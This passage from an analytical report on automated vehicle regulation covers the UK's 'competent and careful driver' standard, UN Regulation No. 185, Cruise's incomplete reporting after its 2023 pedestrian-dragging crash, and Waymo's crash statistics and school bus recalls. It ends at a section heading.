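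The crash rate of such careful drivers is also difficult to work out. Police may record that a driver in a collision was drunk or distracted, but an analyst also needs to know how far people drive in that state without crashing. In an invented example, drivers average 200 crashes per 100 million miles, and half of the crashes involve drivers who were impaired, distracted or breaking the rules. If such driving makes up 10 per cent of the distance, careful drivers have 100 crashes in 90 million miles, or 1.1 per million. If it makes up 30 per cent, they have 100 in 70 million, or 1.4 per million. A vehicle with 1.3 crashes per million miles would fail the first comparison and pass the second.

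### Choosing a standard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, considered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. In January 2022 the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. The government then proposed the "competent and careful driver" standard, which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed.

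The average-driver standard is the easiest to measure but sets a low bar. The no-fault standard is less strict than it sounds, because fault depends partly on what the other person did. Elaine Herzberg was crossing illegally when a self-driving car hit her in Tempe, so the car might have met this standard even though an attentive driver could have avoided her.

The Act allows the minister to require a higher standard than careful and competent driving, but the government decided against it, partly because nobody had a measurable definition of one. Many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard, such as noticing hazards early, were already expected of careful and competent drivers. The government also wants to match the UN rules and fears that extra requirements would delay the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they bring.

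Some respondents thought the "competent and careful" standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) points out that it is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, only 36.8 per cent of people were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5 per cent for a slightly safer vehicle and about 75 per cent for a much safer one.

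The argument about delay is fairly weak at first, because a few hundred vehicles can't save many lives in a year whatever the standard. It becomes stronger as fleets grow, but by then regulators will also have enough data to define a better standard. The government could reasonably start with careful and competent driving as the standard and commit to reviewing it later, but the draft sets no date for a review.

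### Six public workshops

The government also wanted to know what the phrase meant to the public. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held two workshops in each of Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, one for drivers and one for non-drivers. The 84 participants discussed casualty figures, questioned an expert and judged driving scenarios. The results are in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026).

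The share of participants who thought careful and competent driving was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, as the share who were unsure fell from 45 to 17 per cent.

This support depended heavily on how the organisers explained the phrase. Their graph ran from dangerous driving through average driving to careful and competent driving, which they called the "golden standard". They also recommended describing the benchmark as the standard of the very best drivers. The government's draft is less demanding. It excludes data from drivers who are impaired, distracted or breaking the rules, but a driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding without being among the very best. The participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the government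 has proposed.

Their answers also varied with their experience of the roads. Most of the drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. In Stirling, one non-driver thought half of all drivers met the standard, while others equated it with the top 5 per cent. The sample was too small to represent the country, but these differences suggest that a company consulting only its passengers would hear different views from one that also asked pedestrians.

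Participants largely agreed about whom to trust. When the organisers asked which evidence would best show that a vehicle was safe, 35 people chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety figures. Nobody wanted companies to set the standard or, as participants put it, mark "their own homework".

### Behaviour instead of a number

The participants mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as leaving space for cyclists and braking in good time, and seldom mentioned casualty rates. People who answered the government's call for evidence in 2025 had done the same. The government drew five themes from their answers: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with others and adaptability. It based most of the ten principles on these themes.

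Driving examiners already assess people this way. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping. It also uses the phrase "careful and competent driver" and sets a demanding standard for it, which is driving well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

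A driving examiner can assume things about a person that may not be true of software. Anyone who drives well for 40 minutes will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, even if none appears during the test. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them failed to recognise Herzberg. The government expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible only if assessors also test rare situations, which in practice means simulating very many of them.

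Some people proposed a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejected this for several reasons. Britain has no large self-driving fleets to supply the data. Collision rates differ between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local records unreliable. Officials also can't count a vehicle's collisions in ordinary service until they have authorised it.

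The lack of data is a severe problem for deaths, as it is with the EU's suggested limit of one in ten million hours. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−r·n)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−r·n) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

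For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, n is about 300 million miles (480 million km). A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years to drive that far. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 474 million miles. A safe fleet could easily fail this test, because even a fleet with a true rate of half the limit would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death.

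Injury crashes are frequent enough to show much sooner whether a fleet is safer than careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers average one injury crash per million miles, or 20 in 20 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe would have only about a 1 per cent chance of ten or fewer. Ten crashes would therefore be good evidence that a fleet was safer, and the thousand cars would drive 20 million miles in less than five months. So the case against a numerical target is strong for authorisation but weaker for the annual review. The government could set a target for injuries now and apply it once fleets are large enough.

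Regulators could also count events that tend to precede crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is promising, but a measure that distinguishes recorded crashes from normal driving won't necessarily predict which of two fleets will have more crashes.

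### What the draft leaves to other rules

The government left explainability and resistance to cyber-attack out of the principles, although respondents had suggested both. It also left out software updates, passengers' seat belts, cooperation with investigators and the moment when a car returns control to its user. It intends to deal with these elsewhere in the regulations, for instance through conditions attached to an authorisation.

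This is a good argument for cyber security. A car's driving doesn't show whether someone could break into the company's network, and specialists can examine that separately. The argument is less convincing for explainability, meaning how well people can find out why the software did something. An assessor can judge a car's driving without knowing the reasons for it, but after a crash investigators need to know what went wrong and whether it could happen again. In Tempe they could follow the software's changing classifications of Herzberg. An end-to-end system might leave no such record. Japan warned at the UN in October 2026 that failures in such systems can be hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. If the principles leave out explainability, the government needs another rule on it before it authorises the first vehicles of this kind.

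Leaving out the return of control has a similar risk, since the user may have stopped paying attention to the road. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed changes to the UN rules on this point in the autumn of 2026. Their changes would require the car, when it begins to return control, to suspend any entertainment it had allowed only because it was driving and to check that the user is in a physical position to operate the controls.

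The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. British officials have since submitted papers to the same UN group on related gaps. One paper covers what a vehicle must record and report after it stops itself safely. In another, they distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere takes over the driving. The distinction matters for accountability because a remote driver's mistake is much more like an ordinary driver's than a remote assistant's is.

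### UN Regulation No. 185

A self-driving vehicle in Britain will also need type approval, which certifies the technical design of a vehicle model. The government plans to use UN Regulation No. 185 for this approval. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for that regulation and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 in June 2026. The two regulations have the same technical basis but belong to different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

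| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | Serves as a model; each country decides whether and how to adopt it |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An authority or assessor, depending on the country |

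UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation No. 185 was expected to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations' legal notice, issued on 30 July 2026, gives a later date. The regulation takes effect six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object.

The companion regulation has no common start date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries should begin their own process for adopting some or all of it, and explain in writing if they find they can't. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative had told a UN meeting that the Chinese rules would build on the global draft with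 more detailed provisions.

The UN rules cover systems from level 3 upwards and require at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer has four main duties:

- **Safety management system.** It must have processes for managing safety throughout the system's life, and auditors must check them.
- **Safety case.** It must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
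- **Credible tests.** It must show that its simulations, track tests and road trials are good enough to support its claims.
- **In-service monitoring.** It must track how the system performs after approval and report significant safety events.

The first duty is the most clearly sociotechnical, because it concerns the company and not the car. At Uber, an auditor could have found the lack of a safety department and the weak supervision of operators without examining any software.

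The third duty deals with a weakness of simulation. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for instance, assumed perfect sensors, and a manufacturer relying on such a result under the UN rules would have to justify that assumption. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft global regulation, authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence didn't satisfy them.

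Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the UN rules depend more on these processes than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The EU's 2022 regulation, by contrast, includes specific tests with crossing pedestrians and cyclists. The UN approach suits software that changes often and drives in many places. But it requires the authorities to have staff who can find a weak step in an argument that the manufacturer's engineers may have spent years preparing.

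The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). A second phase of the work has already started. In October 2026, officials and industry experts held the first of a series of workshops on applying the regulations.

### Who decides what a careful driver would do?

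Neither UN regulation prescribes one way of comparing a system with a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal from July 2026 that would let manufacturers choose the method. Each manufacturer would explain how it had defined the competent and careful driver and how it had allowed for national differences. It could model a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour or combine several approaches. The guidance would not rank any of these approaches above the others.

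An example shows how much this freedom allows. A car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The reference driver brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time that the manufacturer chooses.

| Reference driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Reacts in 0.4 seconds | Stops just before the pedestrian |
| Reacts in 0.75 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h |
| Reacts in 1.5 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |
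| Had already slowed to 40 km/h; reacts in 0.75 seconds | Stops about 3 metres before the pedestrian |

An automated car that hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h would do better than the second and third drivers but worse than the first and fourth. The fourth driver avoids the collision by anticipating it. A model that starts when the pedestrian steps out would not capture this, whereas an assessment of behaviour would include whether the car had slowed down beforehand. But an examiner might approve of a car's cautious driving without discovering that it brakes too late in an emergency. Each approach can reveal problems that the other would not, so there is good reason to allow a combination.

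Leaving the method open also makes sense because nobody yet knows which is best. A driverless shuttle at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway pose different dangers, and a reference driver designed for one may be useless for the other. If the UN fixed a single model now, manufacturers would design their systems to beat that model, even where it is wrong.

The main argument against this freedom is that a manufacturer can choose the comparison that makes its system look best. Two companies could both claim to match a careful driver while using reaction times of 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, and the public could not easily tell the difference. Many participants in the British workshops would probably see this as companies assessing their own safety, even if an authority checked the result.

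Mutual recognition makes the problem worse because countries that apply Regulation No. 185 accept one another's approvals. A manufacturer could take a weak comparison to the most lenient authority and then sell the vehicle in all of those countries. Britain would have more protection than a country that relied on type approval alone, because the minister must still authorise the vehicle under the Act and Principle 10 would require comparison data that represent careful British drivers.

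The guidance would add no new obligations, but it could help authorities apply similar standards. However, the regulation may take effect before the guidance is ready. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after the regulation's expected start.

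Regulators could preserve the freedom and still get comparable results by publishing a common set of scenarios, fixing the reference driver's speed and reaction time in each, and requiring every manufacturer to run them in addition to making its own argument. They would also need to keep some scenarios secret so companies couldn't tune their systems to the published ones. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which might be a suitable place to develop the common set.

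## The 2023 Cruise crash and the duty to disclose

Safety cases and in-service monitoring work only if companies tell the authorities what their vehicles have done. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to the federal government.

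Most of the public detail comes from two reports that the companies commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed the Quinn Emanuel report with a state regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

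### The crash

At 9.29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, and its driver fled. The impact threw her towards the Cruise car, which hit her at 30 km/h 2.9 seconds later.

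The police considered the Nissan driver most at fault, but the Cruise car had also driven poorly. It had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. While she was in its lane, it accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule on approaching people in crosswalks. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions were consistent with that collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.

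The woman was 6.6 metres ahead of the Cruise car when she entered its lane, and braking at once would have avoided the collision. The car took about half a second to send the braking command, and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her. Exponent thought a human could not have reacted in time either. A careful driver might have done better by slowing down earlier, when the woman became stuck in the next lane.

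### Why pulling over increased the risk

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h. It stopped after six metres because her legs were making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

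Pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets. But pulling over reduces risk only if the space around and under the car is clear. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors that Exponent found behind the decision to move. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would often be reasonable.

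To choose correctly, the software only had to recognise that the car had hit something just after it lost track of a pedestrian. It did not have to detect that she was underneath. Suppose that moving would badly injure anyone under the car, and that waiting a minute for a remote assistant carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally bad injury from a second crash. The car should then move only if its software estimates the chance that someone is underneath at less than 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 risk from waiting is an invented figure, but no plausible figure would have justified moving while a pedestrian was unaccounted for.

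Waiting for a person to check would also have been quick, because remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user or a person has checked.

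### What Cruise told people

Cruise's managers spent the first night trying to correct news stories that blamed their car alone. The video they had at that point ended before the car dragged the woman. At 3.45 am an engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with her underneath, and by morning more than 100 employees knew this, including senior leaders. Cruise then briefed several groups of people.

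| Audience | What Cruise showed on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact | No; staff said the car had stopped immediately |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video | Yes |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | A video that kept failing and stopped before the dragging; the full video by upload that afternoon | No |
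| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody asked, because the regulators had not seen the dragging. The DMV maintains that the video it was shown ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting recalled playing the full video over a bad connection, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

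The written reports are easier to judge. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted a report that omitted it, and a senior lawyer who did know approved the text. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, including about the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition, so the paralegal filed the same account again. Cruise added the dragging to its report on 3 November, after GM pressed for it.

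Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to the government. Employees had planned to let the video "speak for itself". The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

Cruise later admitted a criminal charge that included such an intention, though a company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report, which supports the lawyers' view. But one interviewee said that an employee had remarked after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". Most likely, some of the staff would have answered a direct question honestly but hoped that nobody would ask.

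### Suspension, fines and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall for the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

The financial penalties came later and were small. On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty and required regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its three-year agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The California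 Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

These penalties total about $2.1 million. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. GM did not name the crash as the reason, but the lost permits and the year of disruption probably hurt the business. For a robotaxi company, losing permission to operate is a much stronger deterrent than fines of this size.

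### Three things called transparency

People use "transparency" for three different things, which need different remedies. One is being able to find out why the software acted as it did. Exponent did this when it traced the pull-over to the software mistaking the collision for a side impact. Another is recording data. The car had stored its speed, its sensor readings and a 45-second video from nine cameras. Employees didn't learn that the video was available until four hours after it was ready, but they still had it before their first meeting with government officials that morning.

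The third is telling the authorities the truth, and this is the one that failed. A better data recorder or more explainable software would not have helped, since the people briefing the regulators already knew about the dragging. Sending the video was only a partial substitute for telling them, because it showed the dragging in one of nine small panels. The video was true but not very clear, and Porter and colleagues' ethics case requires both truth and clarity.

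Prompt disclosure matters especially for automated vehicles because a whole fleet runs the same software. On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". If the DMV had known about the dragging, it could have decided for itself whether to take the cars off the road. Instead, other Cruise cars drove for three more weeks with software that might pull over after hitting someone.

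### Reporting duties in the United States

The last of the five rules on computing artifacts forbids deceiving users but does not mention regulators, so the duty to tell them the truth has to come from law. Federal reporting now follows NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if two conditions hold:

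- The automated system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.
- The crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or led to a vehicle being towed.

Companies file monthly reports on less serious crashes. If they learn something materially new about a serious crash, they must update the report by the 15th of the following month. They should tell NHTSA about errors as soon as possible.

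The five-day limit gives a company more time to establish the facts than the old one-day limit did, but it also leaves regulators uninformed for longer while the rest of the fleet keeps driving. Extra time would probably not have changed Cruise's account, because its second report was still wrong a week later. A short first notice followed by a full account would inform regulators sooner and still give the company time to establish the facts.

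The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA counted all 31 days that Cruise's first report went uncorrected, the maximum penalty for that report would be about $864,000, a small sum for a company the size of GM. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the written narrative confidential. If NHTSA agreed, the public might never see a sentence mentioning something like the dragging.

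Enforcement depends on NHTSA noticing what is missing. In September 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The Office of Senator Markey raised a different problem in a 2026 letter. If a severe crash destroys a Tesla's communications equipment, the company's automatic system receives no data, so its safety figures may leave out some of the worst crashes. Even an entirely honest company could fail to record crashes in this way.

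State rules can leave gaps too. California's DMV had a crash form that included a written narrative, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars with a testing permit. On that reading, a company had to give the state less written detail once its cars moved from testing to commercial service.

### Britain's offences

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for a company responsible for automated vehicles, or applying to be, to give the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, withholding relevant information can also be an offence. A partial account like the one Cruise gave the DMV could therefore count as misleading even if every sentence was true. Ignoring a regulator's formal demand for information, or answering it falsely, is a separate offence.

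A more serious offence applies when honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. In a case like Cruise's, this would most naturally cover a second dragging while the company was keeping quiet about the first. The Act also covers the liability of senior managers and of an individual whom the company nominates. American prosecutors charged Cruise as a company, and a company can accept a fine as a business cost more easily than a manager can accept a criminal record.

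### Does strict reporting encourage evasive lawyers?

A common objection is that such penalties put lawyers in charge of safety reports. If a mistaken sentence can lead to prosecution, a company has reason to write as little as the form allows, and engineers may stop putting their worries in writing. Cruise's conduct gives this objection some support. Some employees argued that the required narrative covered only the collision itself, and a lawyer thought even the 30-day report could omit the dragging because a recall notice would mention it. The team also prepared to tell NHTSA that the agency's investigations were "punitive" and harmed reputations.

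Aviation deals with this problem partly by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The NTSB investigates accidents independently, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

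Protected reporting would suit near misses, where the public mainly needs to learn what went wrong. It might also have helped in San Francisco. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and could have told a regulator directly. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee when only a few people were present, so the scheme would also need to protect them from being fired.

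Extending the same protection to a company's account of a serious crash would be a mistake. NASA's scheme excludes accidents and crimes. If Cruise had been immune from penalties, its managers would have had even less reason to volunteer the fact they hoped nobody would ask about. It would be fairer to protect individuals and honest mistakes that a company corrects quickly, but keep the penalties for leaving out known facts.

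Independent investigation is the stronger part of the aviation model. After the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators criticised Uber, Arizona and the federal regulator. The main public accounts of the San Francisco crash came from two firms working for Cruise and GM. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, and neither firm assessed Cruise's safety practices. Britain's Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, which should help if they get the vehicle's data directly.

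Regulators could also leave lawyers less to interpret by asking more specific questions. The form could ask whether the vehicle moved after it first stopped, how far it went, and where each injured person was at the time. An engineer who had watched the full recording would then sign the answers. The company would find it much harder to defend a false answer as a narrow reading of the rules.

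## Waymo's crash record, traffic violations and recalls

The crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA can also be used to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison, and it strongly favours the driverless cars. But since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Almost none of these incidents involved a collision, so they hardly affect the crash figures.

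### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 437 million km (271.3 million miles) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are rounded, and some are calculated from the published percentages.

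| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injury, in a crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| An injury, in a crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

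The result for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. For a count of three, the interval for the true average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent, which is too large for chance to explain.

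The human benchmark takes four steps to build:

1. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and state estimates of distance driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, because a single collision often involves two. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100.
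3. They add injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32 per cent of the total. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. They weight the rates by where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose a city has 2 crashes per million miles in its quiet half and 6 in its busy half. If people do three quarters of their driving in the quiet half, their average is 3. For a fleet that splits its driving evenly, the fair benchmark is 4.

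Without the correction in the third step, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

### Disputes about the figures

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. An obvious worry is that Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and its own researchers devised the method. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. An outsider can't easily find a crash that Waymo never reported, although hiding a serious one would be difficult and risky.

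Doubtful cases are a more practical problem. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report does, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Serious crashes are so few that if three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to about 90 per cent. Waymo also redesigned the page in June 2025 to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025), though rates for minor crashes are still in the downloads.

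Critics could also object that the comparison ignores fault. Like the human figures, it includes every crash in which something hit a moving Waymo, whoever caused it. This is sensible for measuring total harm, but it doesn't show how well the cars drive. Injury crashes at junctions are 96 per cent below the benchmark, while rear-end crashes are only 48 per cent below it. Many of the rear-end crashes could be human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, or they could partly reflect robotaxis braking unexpectedly. Insurance claims are a rough guide to fault, and Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

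The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the cities has much snow. The biggest omission is freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't cover the roads where its cars have recently had the most trouble.

The benchmark also reflects average drivers, so beating it doesn't establish that the cars match a careful and competent driver. Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver only in simulated conflicts. For results on the road, a comparison with newer human-driven cars is a partial substitute. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than vehicles from 2018 to 2021.

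Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, which probably lowers the injury figures a little. But this can't explain most of the difference, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because they are still too rare to draw conclusions from, even after 271 million miles. On balance, there is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets, but only weak evidence about deaths and freeway driving.

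### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and along its whole left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA gave this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation that October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

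Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file when they find a safety defect. Waymo's software is designed not to block priority vehicles, including buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software would sometimes classify the car as an obstruction and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

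Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December. A recall can consist entirely of a software update, as this one did, so the cars did not need to go to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, but no collisions.

The incidents continued. Austin's school district had counted 19 by early December. In one of them, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five happened in November after Waymo announced the update. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because installation took 12 days.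 The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the installation delay clearly can't explain the latest incidents.

One of them had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the morning of 12 January 2026. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A person had overridden the software's correct decision to stop. Better software might have avoided the query, but Waymo could also have changed the assistant's training,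 the view on the screen, or the rule that one answer was enough.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate. It found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is confidential. The public therefore can't calculate how many incidents happened before or after that date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

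These counts don't show whether the correction failed, because the later period was much longer and nobody has published how often the cars meet a stopped bus. Waymo believes that its cars now do better than human drivers around stopped buses, which is possible. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. To test the claim, NHTSA would need the number of illegal passes per encounter, for Waymo and for people, before and after the update. Those four rates would be far more informative than the citations, which depend on whether a bus has a camera and whether somebody issues a ticket.

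### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

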